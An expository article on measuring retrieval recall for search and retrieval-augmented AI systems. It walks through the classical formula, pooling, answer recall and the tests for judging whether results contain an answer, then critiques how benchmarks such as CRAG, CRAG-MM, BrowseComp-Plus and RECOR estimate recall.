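# Measuring Retrieval Recall: Checking Whether Search Results Contain the Answer

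## Retrieval recall and the ways to count a hit

Retrieval recall measures how much of the relevant material a search finds. Librarians and computer scientists have used it since the Cranfield experiments, which tested different ways of indexing documents at an English library between 1958 and 1966. It now also applies to the many AI systems that search before they answer. A *retrieval-augmented system* takes a question, retrieves text or data for it, and gives that material to a language model, the *reader*, which writes the answer. The material may come from a private archive, the open web, or a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores entities and the relations between them as triples (Danube, flows through, Vienna).

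A retrieval system's documents are prepared before any question arrives. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a typical small system and ran it on 500 questions from SQuAD, a test set that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. Muthyam cut the paragraphs into chunks of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. The system turns each question into a vector too, and the retriever returns the k nearest chunks. The system puts as many of these as will fit into the prompt of the reader, which writes an answer. Many systems add a reranking step, which scores the results again and keeps only the best. On the web, a search engine prepares and ranks the documents, and the system gets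 only what the engine returns.

A needed fact can drop out at any of these points. In Muthyam's test, cutting the text into chunks and discarding very short ones destroyed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions at the smallest chunk size, before any search took place. At 140 tokens, it destroyed the answers to 3. With five chunks retrieved, and averaged over the configurations, the results included the right paragraph for 83.4% of questions and the packed text contained the answer for 79.6%. The reader then gave exactly the *reference answer*, the one recorded as correct in the test set, for 36.7%.

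Most people look at that last figure, but it misleads by itself. When Muthyam raised k from three to five, the share of questions for which the search found the right paragraph rose from 77.8% to 83.4%, while the share with an exactly correct answer fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. Anyone looking only at the answers would have concluded that the search had got worse. The drop more likely came from the reader, an old and small model with a limit of 512 tokens. The average input at k = 5 was 470 tokens, so some prompts probably exceeded the limit.

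The source of a wrong answer also determines who has to fix it. If the search results lack the needed fact, the problem is in the documents, the chunking or the ranking. If the fact was retrieved but the answer is still wrong, the problem is in the model or the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for telling these cases apart. Low recall counts as a retrieval failure, whatever the reader then did. If recall is adequate but the answer departs from the retrieved text, the reader is at fault. If both look fine and the answer is still marked wrong, the reference answer or the grading may be at fault, and a person should check. On 600 simulated wrong answers with planted causes, the rule identified the planted cause 91% of the time. Real faults are less clear-cut than planted ones, though, and the rule depends on an accurate recall score.

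*FAIR-RAG* (2025) sampled 200 errors from one system and attributed 32.5% to retrieval, 31.0% to a reader that had the correct evidence but still answered wrongly, and 24.5% to the module that assesses the evidence between rounds of search. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, retrieval accounted for 47%. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied readers that fail despite having the evidence, comparing the internal computations behind right and wrong answers. In the wrong ones, the model drew on the retrieved text shallowly, without tying it closely to the question.

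When a system searches several times, it is harder to tell which search caused a failure, because a bad first search may show up only in the final answer, or a later search may repair it. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of three-step questions. One automatic diagnoser, based on coverage, located 91% of the faults at the first step but none at the second or third, because it attributed 96% of all failures to the first step.

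### The classical formula and its missing denominator

Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto give the classical definition in *Retrieval Evaluation*, a chapter of their textbook. Let R be the set of documents relevant to a request and A the set that the system returns. Then

recall = |R ∩ A| / |R|

or, in words, the relevant documents retrieved divided by all the relevant documents there are. If 40 documents in an archive bear on a request, and a search returns ten documents of which eight are relevant, recall is 8/40, or 20%. (Precision, the companion measure, divides by the number returned and comes to 80%.)

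The numerator is easy to get, because it only requires reading ten documents, but the denominator requires reading the whole archive. Researchers therefore built test collections, each with a fixed set of documents, a list of requests, and *relevance judgements* recording which documents are relevant to which request. Even for these collections, nobody reads every document. Clough and Sanderson, in *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections*, describe the usual shortcut, pooling, in which assessors merge the top results of all the competing systems and judge only those. Documents outside the pool often count as not relevant, so a later system may get no credit for finding a relevant one among them.

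On the web the shortcut is the only option. In January 1997 someone asked on a mailing list how the search engine Excite could know the total number of relevant documents in rival services. Craswell (1997), in *Re: Need help on Search Engine accuracy test*, replied that Excite would have to hire people to read the whole web, which is "almost laughably impossible". Researchers also define the total differently. Zeynali Tazehkandi and Nowkarizi (2020), in *Three approaches to measuring recall on the Web*, found that some mean the relevant pages in the engine's own index and others mean those on the whole web. If the engine's crawler never visited the page that holds the answer, recall computed over the index ignores that page, while recall computed over the web counts a miss, as a system that needs the fact should.

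Clarke and Willett (1997), in *Estimating the recall performance of Web search engines*, developed an early way to compare the recall of AltaVista, Excite and Lycos, which each searched a different set of pages. According to the summary in Nicholson (1999), *Raising Reliability of Web Search Tool Research through Replication and Chaos Theory*, they took 30 queries from students and read the first ten results from each engine. A page on the topic scored 1, a page that merely linked to useful ones scored 0.5, and a duplicate, dead or irrelevant page scored 0. They then pooled the results from all three engines and measured each engine's *relative recall*, the share of the relevant pages in the pool that it had found.

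Suppose three engines find six, five and four relevant pages, and the overlaps leave ten distinct pages in the pool. Their relative recalls are 60%, 50% and 40%. If a fourth engine then finds ten relevant pages that the others missed, the pool doubles and the first three scores fall to 30%, 25% and 20%. Because the pool can contain at most all the relevant pages on the web, relative recall is never lower than true recall, and it may be far higher. When Atsaros, Spinellis and Louridas (2008) used the measure on Amazon's catalogue in *Site-Specific versus General Purpose Web Search Engines*, Amazon's own search, Google and Yahoo! all scored 1, which means only that none of them missed a relevant page the others found.

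How much a small pool leaves out depends on how much the engines' results overlap, and in the 1990s they hardly overlapped. Bar-Ilan (1998), in *On the Overlap, the Precision and Estimated Recall of Search Engines*, collected all the results that six engines would show for the query "Erdos" in six rounds over two months, and found 6,681 distinct addresses. Excite had returned 60% of them and Magellan 2%. *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap* estimated that in November 1997 four leading engines had less than 1.4% of their joint coverage in common. Results also changed quickly, so a recall figure for web search applies only to the day of the search. Nicholson repeated a query about the 1980 US census week by week, and each time between 14 and 19 of Excite's first 20 results were new.

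People who measure retrieval over changing archives still face the same choices, which Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) list in *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* They can fix a benchmark and redo it whenever the archive changes much, estimate the total number of relevant documents, or use a measure that doesn't need the total. Besides pooling, one way to estimate the total is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish. If one search finds 20 relevant documents, another finds 30, and 10 turn up in both, then the second search found half of what the first did. Its 30 documents are therefore presumably about half of all the relevant documents, so the total is about 60. This works only if the two searches find documents independently. Search engines tend to return the same prominent pages, so the estimate is usually too low.

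### Counting questions instead of documents

A system that answers factual questions can mostly ignore the total, because one good page will do. *Answer recall* therefore gives each question a score of 1 if the retrieved material contains the facts needed to answer it and 0 if it does not, and takes the average:

answer recall = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where s is the score of each question and N is the number of questions in the test, which anyone can count. If forty web pages give the date of a battle and the search returns one of them, classical recall is 2.5% and the question still scores 1. In work on question answering the bare word "recall" usually has this sense, and it has it here.

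*Recall at k* is the same quantity when only the first k results count. Take five questions and a search that returns five results for each:

| Question | Where the needed facts are | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which river flows through Vienna? | result 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In what year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse? | result 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Who wrote *The Master and Margarita*? | result 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
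| Who was born first, Niels Bohr or Max Born? | results 1 and 4 together | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| How many steps lead up the spire of Ulm Minster? | in none of the five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Recall at k** | | **2/5 = 40%** | **3/5 = 60%** | **4/5 = 80%** |

Recall at k never falls as k grows. The test includes the question about Bohr and Born because no single result answers it. A tester who scored the results one at a time would record a failure at every k, even though the first four results together contain both birth dates. With so few questions, each one accounts for 20 percentage points of recall.

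All-or-nothing scoring works poorly for questions with many answers, such as one asking for every film by a director. *QAMPARI* (2022), a benchmark of such questions, scores each search by the fraction of the answers it finds, so a search that finds seven of ten scores 0.7. It then averages these scores across questions.

Names for this measure vary. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) uses "top-k retrieval accuracy" for the share of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains an answer. It calls this an upper bound on what an extractive reader, which copies its answer out of the passages, can get right. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) treats retrieval as a strict upper bound on the whole system. That bound doesn't hold when the reader is a language model with *parametric knowledge*,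 facts it learned in training, because the model may well answer correctly even when no retrieved passage contains the answer.

### What counts as containing the answer

Answer recall avoids the unknown total, but a person or a program still has to decide whether the retrieved material contains the needed facts. Researchers have used at least four tests for this, and they sometimes use the same word, "relevant", for different tests.

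In the test collections that Clough and Sanderson describe, a document is commonly relevant if it is *on topic*, meaning it has information on the same subject as the request. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval* calls a passage relevant if it *contains the answer string*, the exact wording of the recorded answer. Under a stricter test, the passage must *support the reference answer* by giving a reader grounds to believe it. Under the last test, the material must be *sufficient*, so that a plausible and definite answer follows from it, even if the test set records a different one.

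Suppose a test set from 2008 contains the question "What is the tallest building in the world?" with the reference answer "Taipei 101". A search today might return any of these:

| Retrieved text | On topic | Contains the string | Supports the reference answer | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Engineers measure a skyscraper up to its architectural top." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Crowds gathered near Taipei 101 for the fireworks." | no | yes | no | no |
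| "Taipei 101 is the tallest building in the world." (an old page) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The Burj Khalifa has been the tallest building since 2010." | yes | no | no | yes |

The string test counts the fireworks page as a hit and the Burj Khalifa page as a miss, and both results are wrong. The support test correctly counts the fireworks page as a miss, but it also rejects the Burj Khalifa page, which is the only one that is up to date. The old page passes every test, because a text can be sufficient without being true. If a search returns both the old page and the Burj Khalifa page, whether the pair is sufficient depends on whether a reader could tell which is newer, and two careful people might disagree about that.

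The way hits are counted can change whether the reader or the search appears to need improvement. *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini* (2019) counted a hit whenever the answer appeared in any retrieved segment, and treated the gap between that recall and the reader's success rate as room to improve the reader. *Revisiting the Open-Domain Question Answering Pipeline* (2020), which used a system called Mindstone, pointed out that string matching overestimates recall when the answer is a common phrase. (Muthyam gives "South" and "5,000" as examples of strings that turn up in unrelated text.) When only the paragraph from which a crowdworker had written the question counted as a hit, the gap nearly disappeared, and the paper recommended improving the search instead. But this stricter count can underestimate recall because, as *QAMPARI* notes, other passages can sometimes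 answer the question. A system may then get credit for an answer but not for the search that found it. Some of the close agreement between Mindstone's recall and its reader's success rate may therefore come from errors that cancel out.

The tests also require different materials. Matching pages requires a *reference page* for each question, a document that annotators have recorded as containing the answer, and works best on a fixed collection where addresses do not change. Matching text or checking support requires a reference answer but no particular page, so either test can run on the open web as long as the recorded answer stays true. A *sufficiency judge*, a language model that labels the retrieved material sufficient or insufficient, needs only the question and the retrieved text, so it can score live questions that nobody has answered yet. Schwartz and colleagues suggest a similar use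 of language models for monitoring, where a model labels each retrieved document as relevant or not in the background while the system keeps answering. Without a recorded answer to compare against, though, a judge's mistakes are harder to notice than a string match on an unrelated page.

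## How the CRAG benchmark estimated its web search recall

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) estimated the recall of a real web search by combining two of these tests, matching pages first and then asking a sufficiency judge. Meta built the benchmark, which has 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general knowledge, and ran a public competition on it that year, the KDD Cup. The search engine and the models date from early 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the paper gives enough detail to check the procedure fairly closely.

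Annotators wrote 2,425 of the questions, called *web questions*, which are things a person might plausibly ask a search engine. The other 1,984, the *graph questions*, came from a knowledge graph. The team wrote more than 600 templates, such as "what is the first album of [music artist]?", and took both the names to fill them and the answers from the graph. They drew about a third of the names from popular entities, a third from moderately popular ones and a third from obscure ones.

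### From question to hit

Yang and colleagues sent the text of each question, unaltered, to the Brave search API, an interface through which programs can query the Brave search engine. They stored up to 50 full pages per question. The collection holds 220,000 pages, so nearly every question got its 50. To decide whether those pages contained the answer, they worked in two steps:

1. If the reference URL, the address of the reference page, was among the stored pages, the question counted as a hit.
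2. If it was not, Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, received the question, the reference answer and the pages, and judged whether the pages were sufficient. If the model said yes, the question also counted as a hit.

Everything else was a miss. On this count recall was 85% at 50 pages and about 69% at five. At 50 pages it was 93% for the web questions and 74% for the graph questions. The two shares should average to the total when weighted by the number of questions:

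(0.93 × 2,425 + 0.74 × 1,984) / 4,409 = 84.45%

That is just under the 84.5% that would round to 85%, but the two shares are themselves rounded, so the figures agree. With this many questions, the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way on the total and two on the graph questions.

Increasing the number of pages from five to 50 cut the misses from 31% to 15%. The recall for most competitors differed slightly from the 69% measured on the top five pages, because in two of the three competition tasks each system received five pages picked at random from the first ten results. A question whose only useful page ranked third counts as a hit at k = 5, but that page had an even chance of being left out of the random five.

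The 85% figure also applies to the stored pages, not to the text a model read. The simple systems Yang and colleagues tested received only snippets, up to a limit of a few thousand tokens.

### What changing the second step did

*CRAG* first appeared on 7 June 2024, and Yang and colleagues revised it on 1 November. The June version had the same number of questions and pages and the same first step, but in the second step, the team searched the snippets and page text for the fact in the reference answer if the reference URL was missing. This gave a recall at 50 pages of 84% for the web questions and 63% for the graph questions, or about 75% overall. Replacing this search with the judge raised the estimate by ten points, about ten times what chance in the choice of questions would explain.

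The June version also broke the estimate down by type of question:

| Question type | Example | Web questions: recall (number) | Graph questions: recall (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | a person's date of birth | 94% (160) | 60% (1,045) |
| Simple with a condition | a share price on a given date | 89% (420) | 81% (269) |
| Set | the continents in the southern hemisphere | 87% (326) | 23% (186) |
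| Comparison | whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started performing earlier | 97% (350) | 84% (158) |
| Aggregation | how many Oscars Meryl Streep has won | 95% (331) | 91% (149) |
| Multi-hop | who acted in Ang Lee's latest film | 91% (312) | 83% (77) |
| Heavy post-processing | how many days Thurgood Marshall served on the Supreme Court | 75% (150) | 90% (30) |
| False premise | the name of Taylor Swift's rap album (she has made none) | 49% (376) | 0% (70) |

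The bottom row shows the effect of searching pages for the text of the answer. The correct response to a question with a false premise is "invalid question", and a page about Taylor Swift, for example, would not contain those words. The text search therefore found nothing for any of the 70 graph questions of this type. The 49% recall for the web questions presumably came from matching URLs alone. False-premise questions made up half of the web questions that the June version counted as misses. Without them, recall would have been about 91% for the web questions and 65% for the graph questions.

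Other rows suggest mistakes in the opposite direction. Among the graph questions, the ones that need counting or arithmetic scored about 90%, while the simple ones scored 60%. The harder questions probably scored higher because their answers are common strings that turn up in unrelated text, such as a small number of Oscars or one of the two names in a comparison. An obscure singer's date of birth is unlikely to turn up by chance. Some of the simple questions may also have had answers that no ordinary page holds, since 434 of the 1,039 finance questions ask for something that changes by the second, such as a share price.

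A model that reads the pages can, in principle, correct both kinds of mistake. It can accept a singer's discography as contradicting a false premise, and it can ignore a stray "3". The net effect was about 430 more hits. At most about 260 of these could have come from false-premise questions that the June version had missed, so well over a hundred must have come from other types of question. Nobody has published human labels for these pages, so it is not known how many of the 430 were false misses in the June version and how many are mistakes by the judge.

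### A procedure that can only add hits

Let u be the share of questions whose reference URL is among the stored pages, and j the share of the remaining questions that the judge accepts. Then

estimated recall = u + (1 − u) × j

The judge only checks questions that failed the first step, so it can't overturn a URL match. Adding a second, third or fourth step can therefore only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

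A URL match can also be wrong. The recorded page may have held only one of the two facts that a comparison needs, or the stored copy may lack text that a browser would load separately. Suppose URL matching wrongly accepts 4% of the questions whose pages lack the answer and misses 40% of the questions whose pages have it. Suppose the judge then checks the questions that URL matching did not accept, and gets 10% wrong in both directions. The whole procedure misses only 4% of the questions it should accept, because both steps must miss a question for it to be rejected. But it accepts 13.6% of the questions it should reject, because a mistake in either step is enough.

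The final figure can also be too low. When the pages answer nearly every question, few questions are left to accept wrongly, and even a 4% rate of false misses can outweigh the wrong acceptances. With the error rates above, the estimate is too high if true recall is below about 77% and too low if it is above that. This kind of procedure therefore inflates recall more when the questions are harder for the search engine, which is a problem when comparing an easy set of questions with a hard one.

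Annotators recorded reference URLs only for the web questions, so for the graph questions u is zero and the 74% is the share that the judge accepted. The true recall could be higher or lower, depending on the judge's errors. If the pages answered 80% of the graph questions, a judge that wrongly rejected 10% of those and wrongly accepted 10% of the rest would accept 74% overall. If the pages answered only 70%, a judge that wrongly rejected 5% of those and wrongly accepted 25% of the rest would also accept 74%.

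### Where the reference pages came from

The weakness of the 93% figure comes from an earlier step, when annotators created the web questions. They wrote questions that a web search could plausibly answer, and the team ran a search for each. If the results contained the answer, annotators recorded it along with the page's URL. They searched further only if the results didn't contain the answer.

For many web questions, then, the annotators took the reference page from search results. If those were the same results the team stored, as the description suggests, these questions were certain to count as hits. In that case, the first step tests recall only for questions where the annotators had to look elsewhere for a reference page.

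The choice of questions also pushes the estimate up. *Supplemental Materials*, the datasheet that accompanies the benchmark, describes the web questions as human-written ones "which likely have an answer from web search". People who write questions with a search engine in mind will tend to avoid those it handles badly. The 93% figure is probably fair for such questions, but too high for the questions real users ask.

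By contrast, nobody checked beforehand whether the web could answer the graph questions, and two thirds of them concern things that few people look up. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower recall on these questions to this obscurity, since pages about little-known entities may not be among the 50 that the search engine returns. Real users ask more about popular subjects, so if the judge is reliable, 74% may be too low an estimate for them.

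The overall 85% is an average of the recall on web questions and graph questions, weighted by the proportion of each. With four web questions to every graph question, and the same search and judge, it would have been 89%. The two separate figures are more useful than the total for guessing the recall of a similar search on other questions.

### A judge that nobody tested

Yang and colleagues did validate two language models, but for a different job. To score the competition they needed to grade answers automatically, so they had ChatGPT and Llama 3 70B label each answer as accurate, incorrect or missing, and compared the labels with those of human graders. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, was 94.7% for ChatGPT and 98.9% for Llama 3. (For accurate answers, the F1 reported for ChatGPT is 92.0%, but the precision and recall beside it give 95.4%, so its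 average should probably be 95.8%.)

Llama 3 70B was also the sufficiency judge, but its 98.9% average as a grader doesn't show how accurately it judged sufficiency. A grader compares one short answer with another, and a third of the average comes from recognising replies such as "I don't know", on which both models were perfect. A sufficiency judge must find a fact somewhere in dozens of web pages, or establish that it isn't there. Yang and colleagues don't report error rates for that task or give the prompt.

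The CRAG paper also doesn't explain how the model took in 50 pages. *URAG* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the CRAG data, puts the average page at about 15,400 words and 361,000 characters. At 23 characters per word, the count evidently includes a lot of HTML, so the readable text must be much shorter. Even so, 50 pages would not have fit in Llama 3 70B's context window of about 8,000 tokens.

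If the team cut the pages down to fit, the model may have missed answers in the parts it never saw, which would make 85% too low. If the model instead judged the pages one at a time and a single yes counted as a hit, false hits could inflate the estimate. With a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each useless page, and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one false hit would be about 5% over five useless pages and about 39% over 50. Some of the climb from 69% to 85% would then come from these false hits, and measured recall would keep rising with k even if the extra pages contained nothing useful.

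The public release covers 2,706 of the questions. According to the *CRAG Dataset Documentation* from AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, each question comes with the reference answer, other valid answers, and the address, snippet and full HTML of every stored page, but there is no field for the reference URL. Outside researchers can run a newer judge on the stored pages and have people check a sample of its verdicts, but they can't repeat the URL match or find out what u was.

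The lack of labels showing which passages were relevant made it harder to compare retrieval methods during the competition. DeHaven (2024) tried four ways of ranking passages for *MARAGS*, a system that took second place in one task, and compared them by the accuracy of the final answers on 500 questions. The best method reached 32.8% and the next two 31.0% and 30.8%. These differences are probably too small to distinguish the methods with 500 questions. DeHaven suggested having a language model label the passages but did not try it.

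### The successor, CRAG-MM

Yang and colleagues pointed out that others could pool their 220,000 pages into one collection and build a search engine over it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CRAG-MM*, did much the same for a new benchmark, with questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. It has about 6,500 single questions and 2,000 conversations. They estimate that the first 50 results of its web search contain the facts needed for 88.6% of the questions. (The benchmark also has an image search, with a separate recall figure.)

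A text search can't take a photograph, and a question like "how much is this vehicle?" makes no sense without one. An annotator who could see the picture therefore wrote a query that stands on its own, such as one asking the price of a 2024 Volkswagen Tiguan. To make the search harder, the team added deliberately off-target queries, some naming only the car and others naming a similar one, such as a Toyota RAV4. They sent every query to Brave, took up to 20 URLs from each, and kept up to 50 distinct pages per question. They then pooled the pages for all the questions, about 800,000, split them into 2.7 million chunks of 512 tokens, and built a vector search over the chunks.

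The useful pages are thus in the collection largely because someone who already knew what was in the photograph had searched for them. The 88.6% measures how well the new search finds them again among the distractors. It is little evidence of how often a search of the open web would have found them. Early studies of search engines faced the same gap between an index and the web.

A system that competes on the benchmark must also write its own query. In the team's baseline, a small Llama model did this from the photograph, the question and the results of the image search. If the model mistakes the Tiguan for a RAV4, its query will retrieve the pages that the team included as distractors. Wang and colleagues don't say which queries produced the 88.6%, or how they decided that a set of pages contained the facts. If they used the annotators' queries, 88.6% is closer to a ceiling than to what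 a competing system could expect. They again validated a model, GPT-4o, which agreed with human graders 99.1% of the time, but they validated it for grading answers. The two benchmarks use different kinds of question and different collections, and the method behind the 88.6% is undescribed, so the 3.6-point difference from CRAG's 85% is not evidence that web search improved between 2024 and 2025.

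## Matching known source pages and known answer text

Checking whether a search returned a recorded page, as in the first step of CRAG's estimate, is the cheapest way to measure recall, because nobody has to read the results. The main difficulty is deciding when two addresses lead to the same page. On the open web, a typical procedure has four steps:

1. Normalise each URL. Put the site name in lower case, treat http and https as the same, and drop a leading "www", a trailing slash, anything after a # sign and any tracking codes.
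2. Follow redirects, so that an old or shortened address becomes the page's current one.
3. Compare each result with the question's reference pages.
4. Count the question as a hit if any of the first k results matches, and divide the hits by the number of questions.

Matching pages by address requires deciding what to do with the characters after the question mark. Some sites use them only to track visitors, while others use them to choose the article. A program that always keeps them will miss matches on the tracking sites, and one that always drops them will treat every article on the other sites as the same page.

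The tester also has to choose what to compare. Comparing only the site avoids most of these problems, but then any Wikipedia article counts as a hit for a question whose reference page is on Wikipedia. In a fixed collection, each document has an ID, so there is nothing to normalise. But many systems retrieve chunks, and the ID may belong to the chunk or to the whole document. If it belongs to the document, a search scores a hit even when it returns the wrong chunk of the right document. If it belongs to the chunk, a search that returns the next chunk scores a miss, even if that chunk contains the same fact.

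Page matching also produces false hits when a page has changed since the annotators read it, or when the system gets the address but can't read the text. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran into the second problem while building *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test set for search agents, which are language models that search repeatedly before they answer. They asked OpenAI's o3 model to find web pages supporting the answers to hard questions. It cited pages for 1,142 questions, but for 137 of those (12%) they could not download at least one page, in some cases because o3 had made up the address. They dropped all 137 questions. If they had kept those questions and tested on the live web, an unreadable page would have counted as a hit whenever a search engine returned its address, and an invented page would have been a miss for every search engine.

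### Evidence recall in a fixed collection

BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. A typical question describes something through clues. One asks for the name of the room that a bestseller's author credited, in the introduction, with getting the book started. The question describes the author only through details such as being the eldest of three children and a former reporter. (The author is Betty Friedan and the room is the Frederick Lewis Allen Room of the New York Public Library.) Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported every clue. On average, a question has 6.1 *evidence documents*, each of which supports at least one clue, and 2.9 of these are *gold documents*, which contain the final answer.

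One page is rarely enough for such questions, so people score each question by the share of its listed documents that the agent found. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, define it as

evidence recall = |R ∩ E| / |E|

where R is the set of documents that the agent retrieved over all its searches for the question and E is the set of evidence documents. They average this over the questions. It is the classical recall formula again, with the list of evidence documents in place of the unknown total. An agent that finds three of six listed documents scores 50%, whether or not those three were enough to answer.

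The result depends on which list the tester uses. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) counts a document as evidence only if its ID is on the evidence list, however closely it relates to the question. To decide whether an agent had the evidence and failed to use it, the paper switches to the gold list because it treats a gold document as sufficient to derive the answer. But the annotators chose gold documents because they contain the answer, which is a weaker condition. For example, a history of the library can name Friedan and the room without mentioning that Friedan was the eldest of three children, which the agent needs to know it has the right author.

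In the BrowseComp-Plus collection, evidence recall and answer accuracy are close. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the search software that Vuong and colleagues built reached an evidence recall of 94.5% and answered 94.9% of the questions correctly. The two measures differ widely in a collection that was not built around the questions. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, adapted 80 of the questions to a collection of 553 million web documents, where many pages give the same fact. They listed about 143 relevant documents per question, including copies and near-copies. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 12.1% of the listed documents and answered 85.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers came from knowledge the model gained in training, since it answered 52.5% without searching. But an agent can also answer a question by finding one good page for each clue, and its recall will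 be low if each of those pages has twenty equivalents.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore also split each question into the facts it depends on, which they call hops, and measured the share of hops that at least one retrieved document supports. GPT-6.1 Sol covered 75.5% of the hops on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. On HotpotQA, an older test set whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it retrieved 17.2% of the listed documents but covered 90.2% of the hops. Hop coverage is much closer to answer recall, though it still gives partial credit to a search that found three of four facts and so could not determine the answer.

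These lists can't be complete. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had language models judge only those documents retrieved by three agents that contained certain phrases written for each hop. A document that states the fact in other words could go unjudged and, as with pooling, count as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues met the same problem when they enlarged their collection from 100,195 documents to about 9.8 million. Their best retriever's evidence recall in the first five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, but some of the new documents that pushed the listed ones down may have been useful. Some of the drop was real, since the accuracy of one agent using that retriever also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%.

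### When the answer is on a page nobody listed

Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how often a search that returns none of the reference documents still finds the answer. They used 858 turns from the 211 dialogues in the development part of RECOR, a test set of conversations on subjects such as law, biology and drones. Each turn is a short question that depends on earlier ones and has its own reference documents and reference answer.

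They compared four retrievers. The weakest used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and searched with only the current question. The next used BM25 with the earlier dialogue as well. The third combined three BM25 searches with queries expanded by a language model, and the strongest added a vector search to that. For each retriever, the language model phi-4 read the dialogue, the question, the reference answer and the first five documents, and labelled the documents as supporting the core of the answer, part of it, or none of it.

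| | BM25, question only | BM25 with dialogue | Expanded queries | Expanded queries and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality (nDCG@10, from 0 to 1) | .18 | .44 | .55 | .59 |
| Turns with a reference document in the first five | 28% | 65% | 77% | 82% |
| Of the other turns, share where the answer was there anyway | 28% | 45% | 68% | 72% |
| Precision of "no reference document" as a sign that the answer is missing (phi-4) | .68 | .44 | .18 | .10 |
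| The same, with Qwen3-14B as judge | .84 | .69 | .29 | .21 |
| The same, in the blind audit | .70 | .62 | .23 | .21 |

The precision figures exclude partial cases. With expanded queries, for example, phi-4 labeled 133 of the results without a reference document as supporting the answer and 30 as not supporting it, so the precision is 30/163, or .18. With the strongest retriever, nine in ten of the misses that were not partial cases were false, meaning that the results did support the answer.

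The precision falls partly because real failures become rare. Over all 858 turns, phi-4 judged 386 sets of results insufficient for the weakest retriever and 42 for the strongest. But the label also becomes less able to separate insufficient results from sufficient ones. The share of insufficient results that it flags, minus the share of sufficient results that it wrongly flags, fell from .52 to .15.

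Whether document matching understates recall on this test depends a good deal on whether partial support counts as enough. Matching gives the weakest retriever a recall of 28% and the strongest 82%. If partial support counts, phi-4's labels give 55% and 95%, so matching is too low by about 27 points for the weakest retriever and 13 for the strongest. The error in the total shrinks even as the individual misses become almost meaningless. Matching also exaggerates the improvement from the weakest to the strongest, at 53 points instead of 40. If partial support doesn't count, matching roughly agrees with phi-4's labels, and with Qwen3-14B as judge, it gives the three stronger retrievers a recall that is slightly too high.

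Kochergin and Konovalov looked at where the unlisted answers came from. With expanded queries, the answer in 41% of the false misses came from a decoy, a document that the builders of the test set had collected for the same question and marked as irrelevant. In another 19% it came from a reference document for a different turn, in 14% from a near-copy of a reference document, and in 13% from another chunk of the reference page. One question was why glucose meters don't react to other sugars. The search missed the reference document but returned a decoy with the same passage word for word, explaining that the enzyme in the meter is specific to D-glucose.

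Phi-4 could be too generous, of course, crediting any document on the right subject. Kochergin and Konovalov ran several checks on this:

- *Near-verbatim copies.* They counted the results without a reference document that nevertheless contained a near-copy of one, which needs no judge. The share was 1.6% for the weakest retriever, 6.0% for BM25 with dialogue, 16.4% for expanded queries and 9.5% for the strongest. This is a minimum for the rate of false misses, and it is far below phi-4's figures.
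- *A blind audit.* Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 250 sets of results without knowing which retriever had produced them or whether they held a reference document. Two runs followed different procedures and a third settled their disagreements. (The auditor was a model, and the expanded queries came from a model of the same family.)
- *A negative control.* They gave the judges documents retrieved for a different dialogue on the same broad subject. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 sets and phi-4 accepted 35, or 4.1%. Correcting for phi-4's generosity lowers the 72% in the table to 70%.
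- *A reader test.* They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer from the retrieved documents. Where phi-4 had found a false miss, the answer was right 62% to 67% of the time. Where phi-4 had found the documents insufficient, it was right 23% to 30% of the time, and with no documents 1%. They ran this on all the retrievers except the strongest.

The negative control can't rule out that phi-4 too readily labels documents about the same question as sufficient. Those documents are harder to judge, but the reader test helps check for this error. It also suggests that phi-4 may make the opposite error. A quarter of the reader's answers from "insufficient" documents are correct, possibly because some of those documents contain answers that phi-4 missed.

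The judges agreed on the trend much better than on single cases, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across all three labels, kappa was .44 between phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, .38 between phi-4 and the audit, and .49 between Qwen3-14B and the audit. Without the partial cases, these rose to .74, .59 and .79, which means much of the disagreement was about partial answers. Four smaller models showed the same fall in precision but were far too lenient. They accepted between 7% and 31% of the unrelated documents in the negative control, and their kappa with the audit was only .18 to .25.

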